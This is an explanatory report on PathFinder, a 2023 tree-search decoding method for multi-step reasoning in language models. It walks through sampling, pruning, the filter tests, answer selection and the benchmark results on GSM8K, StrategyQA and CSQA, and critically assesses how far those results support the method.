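# PathFinder: Golovneva and colleagues' tree search over reasoning steps

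## What PathFinder is and the ideas it builds on

PathFinder is a search method for improving a language model's answers to problems that take several steps of reasoning, without further training. For each question, it grows a tree. Each node is a reasoning step, a sentence or short passage of a worked solution, and each path from the root to a finished leaf is a complete chain of steps ending in an answer. The method discards weak branches as the tree grows and then picks one finished chain. Golovneva, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *PATHFINDER*, took inspiration from beam search, an older procedure that keeps several partial texts as candidates instead of one.

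PathFinder's seven authors (Olga Golovneva, Sean O'Brien, Ramakanth Pasunuru, Tianlu Wang, Luke Zettlemoyer, Maryam Fazel-Zarandi and Asli Celikyilmaz) worked at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in December 2023 and also published it through R0-FoMo, a workshop on the robustness of few-shot and zero-shot learning at that year's NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Two later, unrelated projects share the name. *PATHFINDER* (Maram, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of training models to answer questions from retrieved documents. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents PathFinder-PRM, a model that grades the steps of mathematical solutions.

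### Tokens and chains of thought

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the next token after "So long and thanks for" has a 0.44 probability of being "all" and a 0.33 probability of being "the". Some rule picks one token, the program appends it, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text, so each chosen token becomes part of the input for all later ones.

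One of the worked examples in PathFinder's prompts asks how much money Olivia has left if she starts with $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. A model can answer with just a number. Chain-of-thought prompting, which leaves the model itself unchanged, gets it to write out the working first by putting a few solved problems, with their working, before the new question. The model continues in the same manner, first finding the price of the bagels, 5 × 3 = 15 dollars, and then subtracting that from Olivia's money, 23 − 15 = 8 dollars.

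Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced the technique and tested why it helps. When they had the model print a row of dots in place of the working, it did about as well as with no working. Working that came after the answer did not help either. The gain seems to come from steps that the model writes before the answer and can then build on. In 2022, at least, the gain appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while smaller ones produced fluent chains that made no sense. PathFinder's generator is much smaller, with about 7 billion parameters.

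### Choosing the next token

The prompt leaves open how to choose each token, which researchers call decoding. Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. It is cheap, but it can miss the most probable text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

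Here x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the solution. Suppose two tokens could open the bagel solution, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after the first and 0.9 after the second. Greedy decoding picks the first token and produces a solution with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, but starting with the second token could have given one with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. This is why Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, describe greedy decoding as only an approximate search for the most probable sequence.

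Beam search fixes this fault. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by one token, ranks all the extensions by total probability and keeps the most probable ones for the next round. When it keeps two partial texts, it finds the route with probability 0.36. But the most probable text is not always the best. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used beam search with 32 partial texts to continue a news story with GPT-2 Large, a model from that year, and the output kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. This problem is worst in open-ended writing and less severe in translation and similar tasks.

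The alternative is to sample, which means drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities, so that repeated runs give different solutions. Temperature, top-k and top-p control how far the draw can depart from the most probable token, as the bagel problem shows. PathFinder's generator belongs to Meta's LLaMA model family, which splits every number into single digits (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*), so the model needs two choices to write "15". Suppose it has reached "5 × 3 = 1" and gives the next digit these invented probabilities: 0.70 for "5", 0.15 for "8", 0.10 for "3" and 0.05 for "0".

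- **Temperature (T)** reshapes the probabilities. The model computes a raw score u for each token, and the probability of token i is exp(uᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(uⱼ/T) over all tokens. At T = 1 the figures stay as they are, and the draw goes wrong three times in ten. At T = 0.5 the "5" rises to 0.93.
- **Top-k** keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales them. With k = 2 the "5" has 0.82 and the "8" has 0.18.
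- **Top-p** keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.5 the "5" fills the quota alone, and the draw has only one possible result.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p because no single k suits every position: some have hundreds of reasonable continuations and others have one.

PathFinder samples its steps with temperature T = 1.0, top-k cut-off k = 40 and top-p cut-off p = 0.5. Golovneva and colleagues describe these settings as a way to make the samples more diverse. The samples are more diverse than under greedy decoding, but compared with plain sampling at the same temperature, both cut-offs can only remove options. The p = 0.5 cut-off is severe because it forces the greedy choice wherever one token has at least half the probability. Two candidate steps can therefore diverge only at a position where no token has that much.

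### Voting over whole chains

Sampling makes it possible to solve the same problem many times and compare the results. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains per question, kept only the final answers and chose the most common one. If five attempts at the bagel problem give 8, 8, 5, 8 and 38, the answer is 8. The researchers hypothesized that correct chains reach the same answer even when their wording or route differs, while incorrect chains reach a variety of answers.

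On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, this voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Small models gained fewer percentage points. Touvron and colleagues measured an increase from 11.0% to 18.1% for LLaMA-7B with 100 chains, so even a weak model produces right answers that a vote can pick out.

A side result from Wang and colleagues raises a doubt about how PathFinder prunes its tree. When they weighted each vote by the probability the model assigned to the chain, averaged over the chain's length, accuracy on GSM8K barely changed (74.1%). The model assigned about the same probability to good and bad chains. PathFinder prunes with a similar probability, computed one step at a time. Good and bad steps may be easier to tell apart this way than good and bad chains, but this has to be demonstrated.

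### Why an early mistake stays

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had pointed out in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that models that generate text token by token "have no mechanism to correct their own errors". Suppose the model samples "8" in the bagel problem, so that the first step reads 5 × 3 = 18. The second step correctly subtracts 18 from 23 and gets 5, but the answer is wrong because of one digit in the first step, which ordinary decoding never revisits.

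Longer problems make this worse. If every step has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a two-step solution comes out right 81% of the time and an eight-step solution 43%. Golovneva and colleagues give this accumulation of errors as their reason for building PathFinder, together with the difficulty of judging whether each step helps the chain along. (A model can also write a correction further down the page, and models with training in long reasoning now do so. LLaMA-7B had no such training.)

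Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong reasoning chains from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and judged 46% of them almost correct, with a calculation slip, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. These chains are the natural targets for a search over steps, because a better single step could fix them. The other 54% had misunderstood the problem or lost coherence. Replacing a step helps there only if it happens early and the model is capable of understanding the problem better. This second group would probably be larger for a model a twentieth of the size.

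Self-consistency samples each reasoning chain from scratch rather than repairing a faulty one, so a solution with four good steps and a bad fifth contributes one wrong vote. A tree search can keep the four good steps and try several alternatives for the fifth.

### Steps as branches

Token-level beam search also keeps alternatives, but halfway through a sentence these may be two wordings of the same idea, such as "5 bagels for" and "5 bagels at", which take up places in the beam that a different idea could have had. Half a sentence also makes no claim to check. A program can compare a whole step, such as "The bagels cost 18 dollars", with the question and the steps before it, so PathFinder tests each new step for repetition and contradiction.

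Branching on steps has its own drawbacks. With four candidates at every step and five steps to a solution, an unpruned tree ends in 4⁵ = 1,024 chains, so the method has to prune most branches when there is still little evidence of where they lead. Chains from one tree can also share early steps. If a wrong first step survives the pruning, every chain that continues from it contains the mistake, so agreement among those chains is weaker evidence than agreement among chains that the model sampled separately.

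Golovneva and colleagues divide PathFinder into candidate generation, which grows the tree, and candidate selection, which ranks the finished chains. Selection either favours the chain whose text has most in common with the others or uses a verifier, a separate language model asked whether each chain is correct. The same selection can be applied to whole chains generated without a tree, and comparing the results shows how much the tree adds.

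### The generator and the three test sets

All of PathFinder's own reasoning chains come from LLaMA-7B, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in February 2023. Meta trained it on a trillion tokens of general text, with no special training in mathematics, and Golovneva and colleagues prompted it without training it further. The model was small even by the standards of 2023, and its scores date from that year.

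Golovneva and colleagues tested PathFinder on three sets of questions, and the scores aren't directly comparable between sets. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues built, has 8,500 school arithmetic problems that take between two and eight steps. The answers are numbers and the problems aren't multiple choice, so guessing scores close to zero. Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem.

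StrategyQA has 2,780 yes/no questions that don't spell out the steps needed to answer them. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from one of these questions. To answer it, the reader has to think of comparing when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented. Because "no" is slightly more common, a program that always answers "no" scores 53.9% on the test portion, which is a fairer baseline than the 50% expected from a coin flip. People with access to Wikipedia scored 87%.

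The third set, CommonsenseQA or CSQA, has five options per question, so guessing scores 20%. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, measured human accuracy at 88.9%. A typical question asks where on a river one can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day (at a waterfall). Of the three sets, CSQA least obviously requires multi-step reasoning. The worked examples in PathFinder's CSQA prompt contain only two sentences of reasoning before the answer, which leaves a tree little depth to search. One of the seven examples also contains an error, because its reasoning leads to "natural habitat", which is option C, but its answer line gives B. This probably does little harm, since examples mainly teach a model the format, and Jurafsky and Martin note that even examples with incorrect answers can improve results.

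## How PathFinder grows and prunes the tree

Each tree starts from a prompt that holds the worked examples and the new question. PathFinder then adds one reasoning step at a time to every unfinished branch, in rounds. Two settings control the size of the tree. The branching factor r is the number of candidate next steps that the model samples from each surviving branch, and the buffer size b is the largest number of chains, partial or finished, that the program keeps for one question. A round goes like this:

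1. LLaMA-7B samples r candidate steps from each unfinished branch, with at most 128 tokens per step.
2. The program tests each candidate for repetition and contradiction. If a candidate fails, the model writes another. If two attempts produce nothing acceptable, the program drops the branch.
3. Each remaining candidate gets a pruning score, which depends on how probable the model found its tokens.
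4. If there are now more than b chains, the program draws b of them at random, with better odds for higher scores, and discards the rest.

With r = 3 and b = 3, the first round produces three branches, and PathFinder keeps them all. The second round produces nine, and PathFinder prunes six. The same happens in every later round in which no branch has finished or failed the tests. The search ends when every branch has reached an answer or a maximum depth, whose value Golovneva and colleagues do not give.

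The main text of the paper says that top-k, top-p and temperature can vary from branch to branch to make the tree more diverse. But the appendix lists only one fixed setting for all tree generation, so we can't tell from the published results whether varying it helps. That setting's top-p cut-off of 0.5 also limits how much a larger r can help. If a wrong digit has more than half the probability, every candidate that reaches that point will include it, however large r is. *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024) reports a related problem in another step-level beam search, which performed worse at low temperatures because its samples were too similar.

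### The pruning score

For a step y with N tokens, the pruning score is

π(y) = [log p(y¹) + log p(y²) + … + log p(yᴺ)] / N^λ

where each p is the probability that the model gave to a token, given the text before it. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a score closer to zero is better.

The exponent λ sets how much the formula compensates for length. For example, suppose one step has 5 tokens with probability 0.8 each and another has 15 tokens with probability 0.9 each. At λ = 0 the score is the plain sum, and the short step scores higher (−1.12 against −1.58) even though each of its tokens is less probable. At λ = 1 the score is an average, and the longer step scores higher (−0.11 against −0.22). Golovneva and colleagues call λ a model-specific length penalty and don't report its value, so nobody can reproduce the pruning exactly from the paper alone.

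The program turns the scores into odds with the rule

p(y) ∝ exp(π(y)/τ)

Here τ is a second temperature, which acts on whole steps in the way that T acts on tokens. It starts at 1 and halves after each round, a schedule adapted from Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*. For three invented candidates, the chances in a single draw change as follows:

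| Round | τ | Score −0.5 | Score −0.8 | Score −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 47% | 35% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 76% | 23% | 1% |

By the sixth round, the best of the three would be chosen more than 99.9% of the time, so the search is tolerant at first and strict later. This makes sense if an unlikely opening can still lead to a good result, but it also gives a bad first step a fair chance of being kept.

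There is reason to doubt that the score picks out good steps, because Wang and colleagues found that the model assigned about the same probability to good and bad whole chains. The closest thing to a test is a comparison that Golovneva and colleagues ran on GSM8K's training questions, with τ at 0, 0.5, 1 and 16 and with the halving switched off. τ = 1 with halving worked best. At τ = 16, the three candidates above would have chances of 34%, 34% and 32%, which is close to pruning at random. Since τ = 1 did better than this, the score probably carries some information. Golovneva and colleagues published no accuracy figures for the comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

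The benefit is probably small for arithmetic slips, because the score averages over the whole step. Suppose two 12-token steps differ only in one digit, and the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.45 and the wrong one 0.35. At λ = 1, the steps' scores differ by 0.02. If PathFinder samples one of the two, it picks the correct step 50.5% of the time in the first round and 52% in the third.

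The formula also scores only the newest step, given the steps before it. Once a chain contains 5 × 3 = 18, the step 23 − 18 = 5 follows from it and can score as high as 23 − 15 = 8 does on the correct branch, so later rounds don't tend to remove the earlier mistake. Xie and colleagues similarly observed in their own examples that the generating model's probability depended mostly on how natural the text was, and that a separate judgement of correctness was better at finding logical errors.

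### Tests for repetition and contradiction

Golovneva and colleagues added the two tests to reduce hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported statements.

The repetition test uses the sentence encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 to turn each text into a vector (a list of numbers), then computes the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. If a new step has a similarity above 0.9 with earlier text, the model has to write it again. The contradiction test uses an entailment model (a classifier for pairs of texts) to label the step as following from the question and earlier steps, contradicting them, or neither. The model has to rewrite the step only if the label is a contradiction.

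Four of PathFinder's authors had already measured how well such tests work. In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) damaged some correct solutions in known ways and checked whether automatic scores could separate the damaged solutions from the intact ones. They used Somers' D, which is 1 when a score separates the two groups perfectly and 0 when it is no help. A repetition score using the same encoder as PathFinder reached 0.93 on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the damage was a duplicated step. The repetition scores caught practically all the duplicates, but they were also poor for some chains whose steps were similar without being duplicates.

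That kind of mistake could matter for PathFinder because all eight GSM8K examples in its prompt open by restating a number from the question. The bagel solution, for example, begins by saying that Olivia had 23 dollars. The examples teach the model to write such openings, which the repetition test may then reject. The test may also reject calculations that have the same wording but different numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions with two candidate answers that differed only in a number. On average, the encoders matched the question to the right answer 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MPNet, the model PathFinder's encoder is based on, scored 51.5%. Comparing steps is a different task, but an encoder this insensitive to numbers could easily treat "he had 58 − 23 = 35" and "he had 35 − 2 = 33" as near-repeats.

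Using the same cut-off of 0.9 for every dataset is also questionable. In the ROSCOE experiments, a threshold that separated damaged from undamaged chains in one dataset could mark almost every chain in another as damaged.

The contradiction test has a larger gap. *ROSCOE* used an entailment model from the same source as PathFinder's, and its score for contradictions with the problem text detected negated steps well, reaching 0.86 on a set of deductive arguments. When the damage was a changed number or operation, the score reached only 0.12 to 0.34 on MATH. It did better, at 0.50 to 0.77, on arithmetic problems whose solution is one equation. GSM8K solutions are longer than that but simpler than those in MATH. On GSM8K solutions that a language model had written and experts had marked for errors, the best figure for any contradiction score and any type of error was 0.345.

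An entailment model can miss a contradiction that depends on arithmetic. "The bagels cost 18 dollars" is fluent and on topic, and recognizing that it contradicts "five bagels for $3 each" requires multiplication. A model that doesn't multiply will probably label the pair neutral, and neutral steps pass. The test could even protect the mistake. If a later step corrected the cost to 15 dollars, it would contradict the earlier step, and the program would reject it. This probably did little harm in 2023 because LLaMA-7B seldom corrected itself, but it would be a serious fault with a model that does.

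Golovneva and colleagues do not report results without the tests or how often the tests were triggered. It is therefore unknown how much the tests contribute to PathFinder's accuracy, and they could do more harm than good on some questions.

### How wide to make the tree

The experiments on tree size used CSQA, a set of five-option commonsense questions, and selected the final answer with the n-gram scorer, which picks the chain that shares the most three-word sequences with the others. Each buffer size had a best branching factor, and accuracy fell on either side of it. Golovneva and colleagues explain that more candidates make it more likely that at least one chain is right, but also add wrong chains that an imperfect scorer will sometimes pick. Machine translation researchers had seen the same effect years earlier, when token-level beam search got worse once the beam was too wide.

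Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, worked out how the limit depends on the quality of the scorer. Suppose one candidate is right and the others are wrong, the right one is better by an amount Δ, and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of σ. The right candidate gets a single noisy score. The wrong ones get many, and the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be a flattering one: with n candidates, it exceeds their true quality by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). When this bonus is larger than Δ, the search tends to pick a wrong candidate. The largest useful number of candidates is therefore about

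n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

The search can tolerate between two and three candidates if Δ equals σ, eight if Δ is twice σ, and 91 if Δ is three times σ. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much wider search. These figures assume the worst case, in which only one candidate is right, so real searches may tolerate more.

Dalal and colleagues ran step-level beam search with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions, keeping between one and four chains. When they ranked chains by the model's own probability, a wider search didn't help. At width four, one model was unchanged and the other two lost 5.4 and 3.9 percentage points. When they used a process reward model, which is trained to grade each step, all three gained 3.4 to 8.9 points. PathFinder differs in relevant ways, since it scores only the newest step, samples at random and uses a different scorer for the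 final choice. But its pruning score closely resembles the probability ranking that didn't help here, so good pruning probably contributed little to the results of its wide trees.

A larger buffer raised the best accuracy PathFinder reached on CSQA, but for a given branching factor the gains eventually stopped. At r = 8, the average number of finished chains levelled off near 22 once the buffer reached about 32. Eight candidates at each of two reasoning sentences could give 64 chains. Most of these are removed, and at large buffers a lack of space can't be the reason. Golovneva and colleagues point to the branching factor and the two tests.

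Near-identical candidates may be part of the explanation. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, found similarities above 0.95 between most continuations from the same point on GSM8K. PathFinder's repetition test would catch such duplicates only if it compares a candidate with others from the same branch as well as with earlier steps in its own chain. The wording of the 2023 paper leaves it unclear whether it does. *Chopping Trees* (2025) describes a later method that explicitly compares sibling steps and merges those with the same meaning.

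The plateau also affects how to read the other CSQA experiments. Golovneva and colleagues used r = 8 and b = 128 when they compared ways of choosing the final answer. There were only about 22 chains per question and room for 128, so the pruning score can have discarded very few of them. On CSQA, PathFinder was therefore close to a tree filtered by the two tests alone.

### Trees against whole chains

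The key test of the method replaces the tree with end-to-end generation. The model writes as many whole chains as the buffer would hold, and the same n-gram scorer picks one. On CSQA, the tree won at branching factors of 8 or more but lost at smaller ones. Golovneva and colleagues conclude that the tree is worthwhile only if its steps are diverse enough.

It is unclear how the chains in this comparison were generated. According to the appendix, end-to-end generation used greedy decoding, which gives the same chain every time. If that applied here, the scorer was choosing among identical copies, and the tree beat a single greedy chain. More likely, the appendix is describing the single-chain baselines elsewhere in the paper, and the chains in this experiment were sampled, as they were for self-consistency. The difference matters because beating many independent samples is much harder than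 beating one greedy answer.

CSQA is also an odd choice for settling the question, because its solutions are only two sentences long. GSM8K's longer solutions would be a better test, but Golovneva and colleagues plotted the comparison only for CSQA. When they compared scorers on GSM8K, they used r = 4, a value at which trees did worse than whole chains on CSQA. The computation required may have been the reason.

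### What the search costs

The paper gives average GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour) for LLaMA-7B with a buffer of 8, against eight whole chains:

| Method | CSQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight whole chains | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Tree, r = 2 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Tree, r = 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Tree, r = 8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Tree, r = 16 | 1.4 | 3.3 | not given |

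The model processed questions in batches of 16, and it isn't clear whether each figure covers one question or one batch, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute numbers. At r = 8, where trees began to win on CSQA, a tree took about six and a half to nine times as much computation as the whole chains. At r = 2, where trees lost, a tree took the same amount or less, because its branches share their early steps, which the model writes only once.

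Once the buffer is full, PathFinder samples r steps from each of b branches in every round, so a problem whose solution takes L tokens needs on the order of r·b·L tokens. (The paper writes this as bcT, where b now means the branching factor instead of the number of branches.) Generating b whole chains takes b·L tokens, so the tree should use about r times as many tokens, and the measured ratios at r = 8 are close to that.

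For a 100-token solution with r = 8 and b = 8, the formula gives 6,400 tokens, while 16 independent chains use 1,600. A self-consistency vote over 64 chains would also use 6,400. The formula overstates the total a little because the buffer starts empty. If the solution has four steps of 25 tokens, the first round takes 200 tokens and the other three take 1,600 each, for a total of 5,000. Rejected steps add tokens because the model has to write them again, and the encoder and the entailment model take additional computing time.

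No published comparison gives both methods the same amount of computation. At a buffer of 8, the trees did better than the whole chains but were given much more computation. At a buffer of 128, the whole chains may have been given more, since the model would write 128 of them while the tree ends with about 22, but the paper doesn't report computation for buffers that large.

Whole chains are also easier to spread over several processors, because each can be generated independently. Tree search must pause after every round while the program tests, scores and prunes the candidates. Golovneva and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes a lot of computation, and expect that better pruning functions and scorers would let smaller trees perform as well.

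## How PathFinder picks an answer, and how accurate it was

When the search ends, PathFinder has a pool of finished chains, often with different answers, and must return one. Its basic rule is to pick the chain that has the most in common with the others. For each chain yⱼ, the program adds up its similarity S to every other chain yₖ in the pool:

total(yⱼ) = Σ S(yⱼ, yₖ), over all k ≠ j

PathFinder returns the answer at the end of the chain with the highest total. Golovneva and colleagues justify this with the reasoning behind self-consistency, that a solution is more likely to be right if many different chains support it.

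### Counting shared trigrams

The n-gram scorer, which they favour, measures similarity by counting trigrams, or sequences of three consecutive words:

S(yⱼ, yₖ) = |gⱼ ∩ gₖ|

Here gⱼ is the set of trigrams in chain yⱼ, so the formula gives the number of distinct trigrams the two chains share. Suppose the pool for the bagel problem holds three chains. The first and second share 6 trigrams, the first and third share 2, and the second and third share 3.

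| Chain | Answer | Shared with first | Shared with second | Shared with third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | – | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Second | 5 | 6 | – | 3 | 9 |
| Third | 8 | 2 | 3 | – | 5 |

The second chain has the highest total, so PathFinder answers 5, even though the other two chains agree on the correct answer, 8. A vote over the final answers would have picked 8. The trigram count goes wrong because it treats all words alike. "She has 8 dollars left" shares no trigram with "She has 5 dollars left", which gives a different answer, or with "Olivia now holds 8 dollars", which gives the same answer in other words.

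The formula may also favour long chains, because it counts shared trigrams without adjusting for length. A 12-word chain can share at most 10 trigrams, while a 42-word chain can share up to 40. This is an inference from the formula, since Golovneva and colleagues report nothing about the length of the chains it picked.

Correcting for length might not help, though. Five months before PathFinder, Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023) used almost the same rule in *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, mostly with single words instead of trigrams, and deliberately left the count uncorrected. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a version of their count that also used token probabilities picked a correct program 55.8% of the time. Normalising the count, which removes the advantage of having many different words, lowered accuracy to 46.2%. Always picking the longest program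 gave 44.1%, compared with 43.5% for a random pick, so a preference for length can't explain why the count worked. Programs aren't chains of arithmetic, but the result makes the length bias look less serious than the formula suggests.

The early steps that chains share also inflate the count. Two chains that start with the same 12-word step have ten trigrams in common from that step alone, more than any total in the bagel example. The highest-scoring chains therefore tend to be those whose first step led to the most finished chains, so the pruning and the two tests partly determine the answer before selection begins.

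Some theory supports this worry. In *It's MBR All the Way Down*, Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) showed that several popular selection methods are forms of minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older technique that picks the output with the highest expected similarity to the other outputs the model might have written. In self-consistency, S is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. PathFinder's rule is also a form of this technique, with shared trigrams as S. These methods average over a sample because they can't average over every possible text, so the sample should reflect the model's own probabilities. Bertsch and colleagues use this to explain why self-consistency had worked better on independently sampled chains than on the output of beam search. PathFinder generates its pool with a procedure much closer to beam search than to independent sampling.

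### The other scorers and the verifiers

Golovneva and colleagues compared the n-gram scorer with several alternatives, all choosing from the same trees on CSQA and GSM8K:

- **Answer voting** ignores the reasoning and takes the most common final answer in the tree.
- **Embedding similarity** takes S to be the cosine similarity of two whole chains, using the same encoder as the repetition test.
- **BERTScore and BLEURT** are similarity measures that other researchers had built to evaluate generated text. BERTScore matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context, and BLEURT is a model that learned to predict human ratings.
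- **Informativeness** compares each chain with the question instead of with the other chains. Golovneva and colleagues had defined it in *ROSCOE* as (1 + cos(h, s))/2, where h is the vector of the whole chain and s the vector of the question.
- **Verifiers** judge each chain on its own. The prompt contains five solved multiple-choice examples and then asks whether the new chain is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The probability that the verifier gives to A is the chain's score.

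Informativeness has an obvious weakness in arithmetic, because a chain can stay close to the wording of the question and still multiply wrongly.

The two main verifiers are very different models. Google's FLAN-T5-XL has 3 billion parameters and had extra training in following instructions, using the more than 1,800 tasks described in *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI's text-davinci-003 is part of the GPT-3.5 family and was much more capable than LLaMA-7B.

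Golovneva and colleagues illustrate the selectors with a StrategyQA question, "Can Reiki be stored in a bottle?" (Reiki is a Japanese healing practice, and the right answer is no.) The tree ended in three chains, two of which answered no:

| Selector | Chain A: no | Chain B: yes | Chain C: no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the answer | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Shared trigrams | 28 | 22 | 20 |
| Embedding similarity | 1.44 | 1.49 | 1.52 |
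| BERTScore | 1.93 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| BLEURT | −0.03 | −0.54 | −0.76 |
| Informativeness | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Every selector gets this question right, but the scores are less reassuring. The three trigram totals imply that A and B share 15 trigrams, A and C share 13, and B and C share 7. So A, which wins the trigram count, has more wording in common with B, which contradicts it, than with C, which agrees with it. Embedding similarity ranks the three chains in the reverse order of the trigram count. FLAN-T5-XL gives the wrong chain, B, a 61% probability of being correct. The larger FLAN-T5-XXL gives B 42% and the other two chains at least 98%.

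Across whole datasets, every selector did better than picking a chain at random. text-davinci-003 was the most accurate, at 58.1%, evidently on CSQA. Golovneva and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of a perfect selector, which would solve a question whenever any chain in the tree had the right answer. They emphasize the gap between this upper bound and the real selectors, and think better selection could raise accuracy a lot.

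That reading is too generous for CSQA. With five options per question and about 22 chains per tree, independent blind guesses would include the right option more than 99% of the time. A perfect selector gets credit for these lucky guesses, which no judge could pick out by the quality of their reasoning. The gap is more meaningful on GSM8K, where a chain rarely reaches the right number by luck.

### The main results

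The table gives accuracy scores from 2023, in percent. The last column, calculated for this report, is the average of the three differences from greedy decoding, in percentage points.

| Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | CSQA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, greedy decoding | 11.0 | 61.1 | 43.3 | – |
| LLaMA-7B, self-consistency with 16 chains | 15.3 | 64.8 | 46.9 | +3.9 |
| PathFinder, n-gram scorer | 11.3 | 59.0 | 50.0 | +1.6 |
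| PathFinder, FLAN-T5-XL verifier | 11.7 | 60.8 | 55.1 | +4.1 |
| PathFinder, text-davinci-003 verifier | 15.4 | 61.7 | 56.3 | +6.0 |
| FLAN-T5-XL answering alone | 13.5 | 73.4 | 85.4 | +19.0 |

According to the abstract, PathFinder "outperforms competitive baselines" on three tasks by 6% on average. That figure is the average gain, in percentage points, of the text-davinci-003 version over greedy decoding, which is the weakest possible baseline for a method that generates many chains. The gains were 4.4 points on GSM8K, 0.6 on StrategyQA and 13.0 on CSQA, so CSQA accounts for nearly three quarters of the total. The other two versions of PathFinder did worse than greedy decoding on StrategyQA.

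Self-consistency is a fairer comparison because it also generates many chains and picks among them. On average, the text-davinci-003 version of PathFinder beats it by 2.1 points and the FLAN-T5-XL version beats it by 0.2, while the n-gram version trails it by 2.2. The best version scores 9.4 points higher than self-consistency on CSQA, 3.1 lower on StrategyQA and 0.1 higher on GSM8K. Golovneva and colleagues acknowledge the loss on StrategyQA.

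The self-consistency baseline could probably have been stronger. It used the same severe top-p cut-off as the trees, whereas Bertsch and colleagues note that voting had worked best with settings close to unrestricted sampling, such as a cut-off of 0.95. It also used only 16 chains. Touvron and colleagues got 18.1% on GSM8K with 100 chains, which is more than any version of PathFinder reached. The tree may well have used more computation than 16 chains, but this can't be checked because the PathFinder paper doesn't give the branching factor or buffer size for the main table.

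Small differences in the table mean little. Each entry is a single score with no margin of error, although the method samples at random. On StrategyQA, the best version beats greedy decoding by only 0.6 points, while the standard error of each score would be about 0.9 points even if the scores came from the full dataset.

The n-gram scorer's uneven results may be due to how closely the reasoning chains follow a template. Most of the worked examples in the CSQA prompt first describe what the answer must be like, then conclude that only one of the above choices fits. When every chain copies this pattern, the chains differ mainly in the option they choose, so chains that share many trigrams probably share an answer too. StrategyQA chains have no such template. Jain and colleagues found that their own similarity scores were 2.5% to 3.9% higher for correct StrategyQA chains than for incorrect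 ones with three large models, and 0.1% lower with a fourth, UL2-20B. When the differences are this small, a selector may fail even to make up for the lower average quality of sampled chains compared with greedy ones.

### How much the judge contributed

PathFinder scores highest when LLaMA-7B generates the tree and a stronger model, text-davinci-003, judges the candidate answers. With the n-gram scorer, PathFinder gains 1.6 points over greedy decoding. Replacing that scorer with text-davinci-003 adds another 4.4 points, so by this rough split, most of the 6-point gain depends on the stronger model.

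Text-davinci-003 could also have chosen among the 16 chains that self-consistency had already produced, but Golovneva and colleagues report no such test. A score of 56% on CSQA with those chains would have meant that the tree added nothing to the best result, while a lower score, such as 50%, would have meant that it had helped. The comparison of trees with whole chains on CSQA doesn't settle this, since it used only the n-gram scorer. The main table also has no row for a simple vote over the tree's answers, which would have shown whether the tree produces a better pool than independent sampling does.

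On all three datasets, FLAN-T5-XL was more accurate answering alone than PathFinder was when it used FLAN-T5-XL to judge LLaMA-7B's reasoning chains. On CSQA, FLAN-T5-XL scored 85.4% alone, while PathFinder scored 55.1%. The gap was 12.6 points on StrategyQA and 1.8 on GSM8K. Golovneva and colleagues point out that FLAN-T5-XL's training data included the training questions of CSQA and GSM8K.

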